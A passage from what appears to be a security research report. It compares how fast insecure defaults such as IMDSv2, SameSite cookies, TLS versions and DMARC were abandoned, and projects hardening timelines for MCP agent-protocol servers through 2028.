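Warnings and optional fixes usually led only a minority to adopt the safer setting. Almost three years after Amazon released IMDSv2, 7% of instances enforced it, and at most 4% of first-party cookies had a SameSite label shortly before Chrome changed its default.

Other optional web protections are also rarely used. Two cookie name prefixes stop insecure pages from setting or changing a cookie, but HTTP Archive found almost no use of them ten years after their introduction. *Top 1 Million Analysis* (Helme, 2026) found that 53,130 sites, or 6.5% of those that responded, had a public record of which companies may issue certificates for them, though Helme considers adding one among the easiest improvements a site can make.

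The Secure attribute, which keeps a cookie off unencrypted connections, allows a rough comparison of voluntary and required adoption. In HTTP Archive's data, 24% of first-party cookies had it, compared with nearly all third-party cookies, which need it to work across sites in Chrome. Chrome's requirement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since many third-party cookies come from a few large advertising companies that can change millions of cookies at once.

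TLS 1.2 fits the claim worst, because it had replaced TLS 1.0 on most connections before browser makers set a deadline. However, few people had to choose to switch, because upgraded software used the newer version automatically.

Audit logs for Amazon's managed Kubernetes clusters, which run containers across many machines, are a clearer counterexample. They are off by default, but Datadog reported in 2024 that only just over a quarter of clusters lacked them. Datadog sells monitoring, so its customers want logs, and turning them on doesn't break other software. An optional fix can reach most systems when it is harmless and their owners have another use for it.

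### Changed defaults

More than half of Amazon's newest instances still launched with the old setting in 2024. A changed default should affect new systems quickly and old ones slowly, but Amazon's instances fit the prediction for old systems better than the one for new systems.

Chrome's SameSite switch is the worst fit because it took effect for ten-year-old websites and new ones on the same day.

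### Incidents

Incidents prompted vendors to release fixes but did less to get users to adopt them. Amazon released IMDSv2 soon after the Capital One breach, but for years few customers enforced it. OpenClaw's developers changed their default within days of a disclosure, but most of the instances researchers found soon afterwards still ran old versions. The software's maker gets the bad publicity and can respond with one release, while adoption depends on thousands of owners, most of whom have not been attacked.

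Heartbleed fits the pattern least well, because most owners of vulnerable servers applied its harmless patch within a month. The dispute over launching local commands in MCP is a different kind of exception, because more than 30 disclosures didn't even lead to a new default.

### Removal

Removal worked best where a few parties controlled one side of the connection. For example, four browser makers could end the use of TLS 1.0 on the web without needing millions of server operators to agree.

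Even a company that controls a system will remove an insecure default only if it is willing to cause breakage. Amazon alone runs its metadata service and could turn off version 1 for everyone, but after seven years it hasn't. Doing so would break the production systems of paying customers. Google also controls Chrome, and it kept third-party cookies.

Companies also choose when to remove an insecure option. *Towards Forward Secure Internet Traffic* (2019) examined whether browsers could drop ciphers without forward secrecy. It estimated that 96.78% of top domains supported forward secrecy, but only 78.77% of servers at random internet addresses did. Both figures were lower than those it used for comparison from the earlier removals of SSL 3 and RC4. If a browser maker waits until hardly anyone needs the old option, the removal will go smoothly, but most of the migration will already have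 happened.

### Why similar changes went differently

Four differences between the cases explain much of this:

- who bears the cost of breakage
- who can see in advance what would break
- whether one side updates itself
- whether an exception stays open

On Amazon's cloud, the customer is responsible for the work of changing the default. AWS tells customers to check that their instances don't depend on version 1 before they change the account default. When Chrome changed its cookie default, website owners did most of the repairs, but Google could reverse the change within days if it broke too much.

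Google could also see problems before the launch, because it tried the new default on half the users of its test versions. Amazon's customers have to check for problems themselves. AWS (2024) added a count of the version 1 requests that an instance refuses, which helps them find a broken program after enforcement, but finding it beforehand takes more investigation.

Many email domain owners don't collect reports that could help them move to a stricter DMARC policy. Owners can ask receiving services to report on mail sent in their domain's name, which lets them find legitimate senders that a stricter policy would block. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found that 59% of domains with a valid record requested these reports. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found that the most common record in its data, used by 58,064 domains,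 sets a policy of "none" and lists no address for reports, so it gives owners neither protection nor information.

Large companies were more likely to enforce DMARC. In EasyDMARC's data, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 had a policy of quarantine or rejection, while more than half of the fast-growing companies in the Inc. 5000 that had a record still had a policy of "none". On Amazon's cloud, however, large fleets lagged. One likely reason for the difference is that a big company's specialists can cover a whole domain with a single DMARC record, whereas a big fleet has thousands of machines to check.

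Automatic updates matter because they take the decision away from the owner. Browsers have them, and customers of Cloudflare or Squarespace get something similar when their host changes a setting, but most self-run servers don't update automatically.

Opt-outs can help a secure default last, but they also leave gaps in protection. Apple's SameSite default lasted only weeks, partly because some apps had no way to opt out. Chrome's default has an opt-out and has lasted, though 11% of first-party cookies now use that opt-out. Compatibility workarounds create further gaps. Khodayari and Pellegrino found more than 9,000 sites that gave the same cookie different SameSite policies on phones and desktops, so users of one version had weaker protection.

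In email, the exception is the DMARC policy "none", which Google and Yahoo's mandate accepts. According to dmarcian, a company that sells DMARC services, the vast majority of domains that joined in the 2024 surge kept that policy. EasyDMARC's counts are a little more encouraging, with the number of domains with a stricter policy rising from 233,249 in 2023 to 411,935 in early 2026, which was 43% of the net growth in records. Both can be true if many owners of older records tightened them. The mandate may have led those owners to do more than it required, or they may have had other reasons.

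### Ranking the levers

Vendor mandates have the best record of changing existing systems, though their speed varies widely. Chrome's cookie switch had a half-life of weeks, while the share of popular domains without a DMARC record had a half-life of four to five years over a period that included the start of the mandate. Google controlled the browser's behaviour directly but could only give domain owners a reason to act.

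Breaking changes rank second, though the evidence is thin. They are effective if the old software stops working. OpenClaw's removal of the no-login option reached everyone who upgraded, but MCP's July 2026 revision has so many fallbacks that most old servers can keep working.

Incidents rank third for getting fixes adopted, though they would rank first for getting fixes written. They also give people a reason to use other levers, as the POODLE vulnerability did when browser makers dropped SSL 3.

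We can't compare regulation with the other levers without measurements. The US order on DMARC worked quickly, but the government was instructing its own agencies, so it was acting more like an employer than a regulator.

Amazon's new defaults don't fit any of the four levers. They required no action from existing customers and didn't break running systems, yet adoption sped up sharply when they took effect. A company that sets the defaults for new systems can make a large difference without a mandate, as long as customers keep replacing old systems.

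### What eleven cases can't settle

This ranking rests on only eleven cases, and they aren't independent. Google made the browser or ran the email service in five of them. If Google's mandates work unusually well, the ranking will overstate how well vendor mandates work in general.

There are also too few cases to separate the possible explanations. Four yes-or-no differences make sixteen combinations, more than the table has rows. For example, automatic updates and central control nearly always occur together in these cases, so it's impossible to tell how well one would work without the other.

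The table also includes only defaults that someone has studied, and researchers tend to study a default when it has caused trouble or when someone has tried to change it. It leaves out any setting that has stayed insecure for twenty years without anyone measuring it. Including such settings would probably make every half-life longer.

Several levers usually acted together. The end of TLS 1.0 involved published attacks, a payment card deadline, a joint announcement by browser makers and, last, a formal standard. We can't know what would have happened if any one of them had been missing. Even from the comparison of the same cookies in different browsers, we can't tell whether site owners would have labelled more of them if Google had done nothing.

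### Did old systems simply age out?

The levers may have had little effect, and old systems may have disappeared because people replaced them. The TLS case gives this some support, since use of the old versions fell no faster in the year after the browser makers' announcement than it had before.

The decline of SSL 3 also supports the sceptic. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that 7.2% of web servers accepted it in March 2021, and Kopriva put the share at about 1.43% in December 2024. That decline implies a hazard rate of 0.43 a year, roughly twice the rate for TLS 1.0 in the same data. Yet browser makers were removing TLS 1.0 during that period and had dealt with SSL 3 some years earlier. Replacement of old equipment is the obvious explanation, though newer server software may also have stopped offering SSL 3.

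Ageing can't explain the cookie switch, since the web didn't replace its cookies in six months. Ageing also doesn't always remove insecure systems. In *Support of SSL 2.0 on web servers in 2024*, Kopriva (2024) recalls that about 450,000 web servers still supported SSL 2 in 2023, some 27 years after SSL 3 replaced it. Many were in Kazakhstan, Tunisia and the United States, which suggests that some shared a provider or a type of equipment.

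Cloud access keys are an even clearer problem for the sceptic because they don't expire, so they keep getting older unless something forces their replacement. Datadog found that the share of Google Cloud service accounts with keys more than three years old rose from about 17% in 2023 to 29% in 2026. The share rose similarly on Amazon's cloud and fell only on Microsoft's.

Website certificates expire, and the industry has used this to phase out old ones. On 15 March 2026, a new rule cut the maximum lifetime of newly issued certificates from 398 days to 200. Helme's crawl three months later found that 14.7% of certificates still had a lifetime above 200 days, but because the old rule also limited lifetimes, any certificate issued under it will have expired by late April 2027.

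Two surveys of the share of servers that are insecure can't show whether it fell because owners retired old servers or because pressure led them to fix the settings. Suppose that 1,000 servers are insecure at the start of a year and 600 of them still are at the end. The hazard rate is 0.51 per year whether owners retired 350 and repaired 50, or retired 50 and repaired 350. Telling these cases apart would require following individual servers and recording when each one started, when its setting changed and when it disappeared.

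Such records should help distinguish ageing from deadline pressure. If ageing is the cause, servers from every year should disappear at about the same age, whereas a deadline should make old and young servers change around the same date. A deadline can also lead owners to retire machines early. Comparing insecure machines with secure ones of the same age would show this, since only the owners of insecure machines have a reason to replace them sooner.

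A server's age is the current date minus its starting date, so statistics alone can't fully separate the effects of the three. Isolating a lever's effect also requires a comparison group that the lever didn't reach. For the payment card deadline, that group would be similar websites that don't take cards. For Amazon's account setting, it would be accounts that never turned it on, although their owners may have been less careful to begin with. Amazon presumably has most of these records for its own instances, but it hasn't published them.

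## What the record predicts for agent protocols

By the end of 2028, new local MCP servers will probably protect against DNS rebinding by default, but many remote servers will still have no login or depend on static keys. A few SDK maintainers can change the rebinding default, whereas adding logins and replacing static keys depends on thousands of server owners. Vendor mandates have the best record of changing existing systems, but they don't yet apply to most of those owners.

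### A projection from Amazon's rates

Zhou and colleagues found no authentication on 40.55% of remote servers. Suppose that share now falls as fast as the share of Amazon instances without IMDSv2 did once Amazon began changing its defaults, at a hazard rate of about 0.15 a year at first and 0.30 later. After eighteen months, around the end of 2027, the share would be:

40.55% × e^(−0.15 × 1.5) ≈ 32%

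40.55% × e^(−0.30 × 1.5) ≈ 26%

Both figures are probably too low, because MCP hasn't made authentication the default. While IMDSv2 was optional, Amazon's rate was only 0.026 a year, which would leave 39% of MCP servers open. Some servers are also public on purpose. If half of the open servers are meant to be public and stay open, Amazon's two faster rates would leave 36% and 33% of MCP servers open.

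High turnover could matter more than either of these corrections. In the stock model, suppose that developers add two new servers a year for every existing one, and that owners secure open servers at a rate of 5% a year. The result then depends almost entirely on the new servers:

| New servers without authentication | All servers without authentication after eighteen months |
|---|---|
| 40% | 39% |
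| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 11% |

The official registry has recently grown even faster than this. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers in August 2026. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 49,562 records on 24 October, although the two counts may treat withdrawn entries differently. In its random sample of remote servers, 581 of the 991 with a known history had joined the registry in about the previous two months.

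Padilla's three-day disappearance rate of 41.6% can't be extended over a year, because short-lived test deployments disappear first and the others last much longer. If the rate held, only about two of the original 464 servers would be left after a month.

Registry servers are more stable. Of the 626 that Wang and colleagues could query without a login in October, 68 were unreachable a month later, 46 of them at a single host that had a connection failure. The monthly loss was 11% with that host included and 4% without it. These rates imply a half-life of between six months and a year and a half.

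### One month of observed changes

The same sample gives the most direct evidence of how quickly owners change running servers. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 remote servers at random from the registry. On 24 October and 24 November, they sent each server two requests without credentials, one in the July 2026 protocol and one in the older protocol. Among servers that revealed which protocol they supported, the share that supported only the older one fell from 79.7% to 72.9%.

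Part of that drop came from servers that had stopped answering. Of the 422 servers that had only the old protocol in October and answered both times, 27 had added the new one, a hazard rate of about 0.78 a year. But 16 of the 27 were under a single domain, and without it the rate was 0.32, close to Amazon's fastest rate. The true rate may be even lower, because 17 of the 27 had answered the new kind of request with a login error in October and may already have supported the new protocol.

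There was almost no net movement towards requiring logins. Eight of the 626 servers that had answered without a login in October required one in November, which on its own would match Amazon's rate of 0.15 a year. But six of the 292 servers that had required a login in October no longer did, so the net gain was two.

These probes tested only the opening exchange, not whether the tools needed credentials. One month is also a short period, and the researchers plan a third round around 24 December. Still, the results so far give little support to the 26% projection.

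### What could speed up hardening

A few large clients, such as Claude and ChatGPT, could put pressure on thousands of server owners at once, but their makers have reasons not to. In the November sample, a client that supported only the new protocol could have connected to 149 of the 549 servers that revealed their protocol. A client that refused every server without a login would lose access to harmless servers, such as weather servers, as well as dangerous ones.

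Hosting companies can change the settings of new servers more directly. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers and reached 76, of which 65 were on Cloudflare's network. The hosting platform Smithery required a login on 53 of its 56 reachable servers, and the other three failed to connect properly. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, ten required a login and seven were open.

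The sample exaggerates how concentrated hosting is, because 150 of the 179 addresses came from Smithery's own catalogue. Careful developers may also prefer Smithery. Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, but the other 29 addresses came from the official registry, which didn't launch until that September, so the true date is unclear. Even so, the pattern resembles the spread of TLS 1.3 at Squarespace, where the host made the choice for its customers.

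Other hosts haven't done the same. Developers often put MCP servers on services such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces, which Padilla notes don't require authentication themselves. If these services required a login by default, the share of new servers without one could fall within months. A network company such as Cloudflare would find requiring logins harder than turning on better encryption, because somebody has to decide who may log in to each server.

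Most server owners have to update their own software because it doesn't update automatically as browsers do, but many install new library versions soon after release. In Datadog's November 2026 report, 60% of organisations ran at least one library version that was less than a day old. However, only 21% of cloud applications did, and the median application has 129 dependencies, so one very new package is weak evidence that the MCP SDK is also up to date.

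Datadog recommends a waiting period before installing new releases, because attackers sometimes hijack popular packages and the community usually detects the hijack within hours. A delay of a few days would make little difference to a migration that takes years.

AI agents that write code could make repairs much easier. An owner can ask one to update the SDK, add a list of allowed host names and fix whatever breaks. This won't help owners who never think to ask, and the amount of work often isn't what prevents a repair. Many Amazon customers, for example, never turned off version 1 of the metadata service, even though they weren't using it.

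Agents may have a larger effect on new servers. Kraishan traces most unauthenticated exposure to a few recurring lines in server templates and frameworks, including one that makes a server listen on every network connection. An agent that starts from a template with that line will probably keep it. If the template's maintainers make the setting safer, agents could spread the new version just as quickly.

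### What could slow it down

Most of these pressures don't apply to private servers, because they aren't in public directories and researchers can't scan them unless someone exposes one by mistake. Their owners may also think a server behind a firewall doesn't need a login.

Some projects no longer have anyone to update them. In Kraishan's census, 17,190 servers listed a GitHub repository, and 2,548 of those links (15%) no longer worked. Some owners may have moved their code or made it private, but others have probably abandoned it.

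Active maintenance doesn't guarantee safer settings either, because a developer can keep adding features for years without revisiting the login settings. The median repository had last been updated 16 days before the census, but servers updated in the previous 180 days were about as likely to have a serious weakness as the rest.

Old versions also persist on working servers. In November, Wang and colleagues used their older-style request to ask for the November 2025 revision. Of the 523 servers that answered, 103 replied with the March 2025 revision and 17 with the original from November 2024. Pinned SDK versions could explain some of these replies, but the replies alone don't show the cause.

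Static keys are likely to last because they are convenient, especially when no one is present to log in. According to the official Model Context Protocol roadmap, updated on 16 November 2026, existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens".

Automated software builds are a useful comparison because, like agents, they have to log in to other services without a person. Datadog studied organisations that connect GitHub Actions builds to Amazon's cloud. The share using only short-lived credentials rose from 37% in 2024 to 54% in 2026, so the share still using long-lived keys fell from 63% to 46%. That is a hazard rate of 0.16 a year, or a half-life of 4.4 years. Adoption was lower on other clouds, at 22% on Google's and 5% on Microsoft's.

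### AI that finds flaws faster

The median cloud service in Datadog's data had 4 open vulnerabilities rated high or critical in February 2026 and 16 in November. Datadog attributes the surge in reported vulnerabilities to AI models that are good at finding them, and its figures show a sharp jump after May.

These are flaws in third-party libraries, not insecure settings. The increase could reflect more discoveries, slower repairs or both, so it doesn't give a hazard rate. It also has little to do with finding servers that lack a login, which a simple scan could already find.

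Finding insecure defaults faster should matter more for SDKs, since disclosures have already led maintainers to change the rebinding default. AI models that review SDK code could find similar problems sooner, and a maintainer can fix an SDK in one release.

AI could make server owners slower or faster to change insecure defaults. An owner with 16 serious vulnerabilities to fix may postpone changing a setting that has never caused trouble. But automated attacks could turn a neglected setting into an urgent problem. Datadog describes a bot called hackerbot-claw that spent ten days probing major open-source projects and ran code in most of its targets. On balance, AI will probably bring SDK fixes forward by months but do much less to shorten the half-life of old servers.

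### Official plans and their critics

MCP's deprecation policy assumes a fairly quick migration. Model Context Protocol explains that the twelve-month minimum before removal covers two release cycles, one for SDK maintainers to support the replacement and one for everyone else to adopt it. Few of the older migrations moved most existing systems that fast, so MCP's maintainers may have to wait longer before removing a feature.

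Wang and colleagues cite two studies that also point to slow change. In one, 49 of 51 applications still worked with Python 2 about eight years after the release of Python 3. In the other, a 2026 study by Kim of software that depended on retired AI models, most of the projects that switched models did so only after the retirement date, when requests to the old model were already failing.

*MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) is more optimistic. Jones, a vice president at the Agentic AI Foundation, expects fewer breaking changes, more conformance testing and clearer authorization rules. Padilla sees the lack of authentication as a structural problem, and compares MCP to Elasticsearch and Redis, databases that also shipped without a login by default. The two views are partly compatible, because clearer OAuth rules help developers who use OAuth but don't secure servers without a login.

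The roadmap doesn't resolve this disagreement. It includes work on agent identities and on DPoP, a method that ties a token to a key the client holds so that a thief can't use the token without the key. It doesn't mention mandatory login or DNS rebinding. The maintainers say the plan isn't a firm commitment and that a release may include other work.

The release schedule makes a login requirement unlikely before autumn 2027. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets target release dates of 30 March and 28 September 2027, with later releases every six months. Proposals for the March release must be final by mid-January.

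### Five predictions through 2028

The probabilities below are this report's own rough judgements.

| Setting | Expected stage and date | Likely lever | Probability | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebinding protection in SDKs | Default in every top-tier SDK by the end of 2027 | Incident (disclosure) | 80% | A local web server built from any of their standard quickstarts accepts an unfamiliar host name |
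| Authentication on remote servers | Available but still optional in MCP at the end of 2028 | Vendor mandate | 80% | A revision requires a login by default |
| Static keys | Alternatives available, but at least 20% of remote servers still use keys in late 2028 | Vendor mandate | 75% | A scan with Zhou and colleagues' method finds a lower share |
| Client registration | Metadata documents preferred, with dynamic registration not yet removed in the September 2027 revision | Breaking change | 85% | That revision removes dynamic registration |
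| Local launch of commands | Restrictions available, but not the default in the TypeScript or Python SDK at the end of 2028 | Vendor mandate | 85% | Either SDK blocks unapproved commands unless the developer opts out |

Rebinding protection is the most likely to improve because several SDKs have already changed their defaults after disclosures. The maintainers plan to try generating an SDK and its example code from the specification and conformance tests, which could keep SDKs in some languages from falling behind. But the specification requires only an Origin check, so a generated SDK could omit the more useful Host check unless the tests cover it. Developers will probably still be able to turn the protection off in 2028, because some use custom names for their own machines.

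The share of remote servers without authentication is harder to check than the wording of the specification, but it matters more. There is a 65% chance that a repeat of Zhou and colleagues' scan in late 2028 would find a share between 25% and 40%. A figure below 25% would suggest that a major host or SDK had changed its default, or that platforms had applied their rules to unlisted servers. A figure above 40% would mean that new servers had become less secure or that more of them were public on purpose.

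Static keys made up 29% of Zhou and colleagues' sample. If that share fell at the same rate as long-lived keys in automated builds, it would be about 19% at the end of 2028. The prediction is slightly higher because some owners who add authentication to an open server will choose a key, which is usually easier to set up than OAuth. Directory rules like Anthropic's should reduce key use among listed servers, but they don't cover private servers.

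Under Model Context Protocol's timetable, the maintainers could remove dynamic client registration in the September 2027 release at the earliest, but they may leave it in place. They still hadn't removed SSE twenty months after first deprecating it, and according to the protocol's documentation, the Python SDK still implements every feature the July revision retired. There is about a 60% chance that dynamic registration remains in the specification through the end of 2028. Even if the maintainers remove it, SDKs could keep it for older revisions, and authorization servers could keep accepting it.

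Local launch is the default least likely to change in the SDKs because the maintainers consider it normal behaviour. The Model Context Protocol roadmap includes a proposal to send web-style messages over stdio, but the host would still start the server as a program on the user's machine. Restrictions are more likely to come from the applications that launch these programs, as in Microsoft's preview for Windows. The EU's secure-default rule could add pressure from December 2027 if regulators decide that unrestricted launching is insecure.
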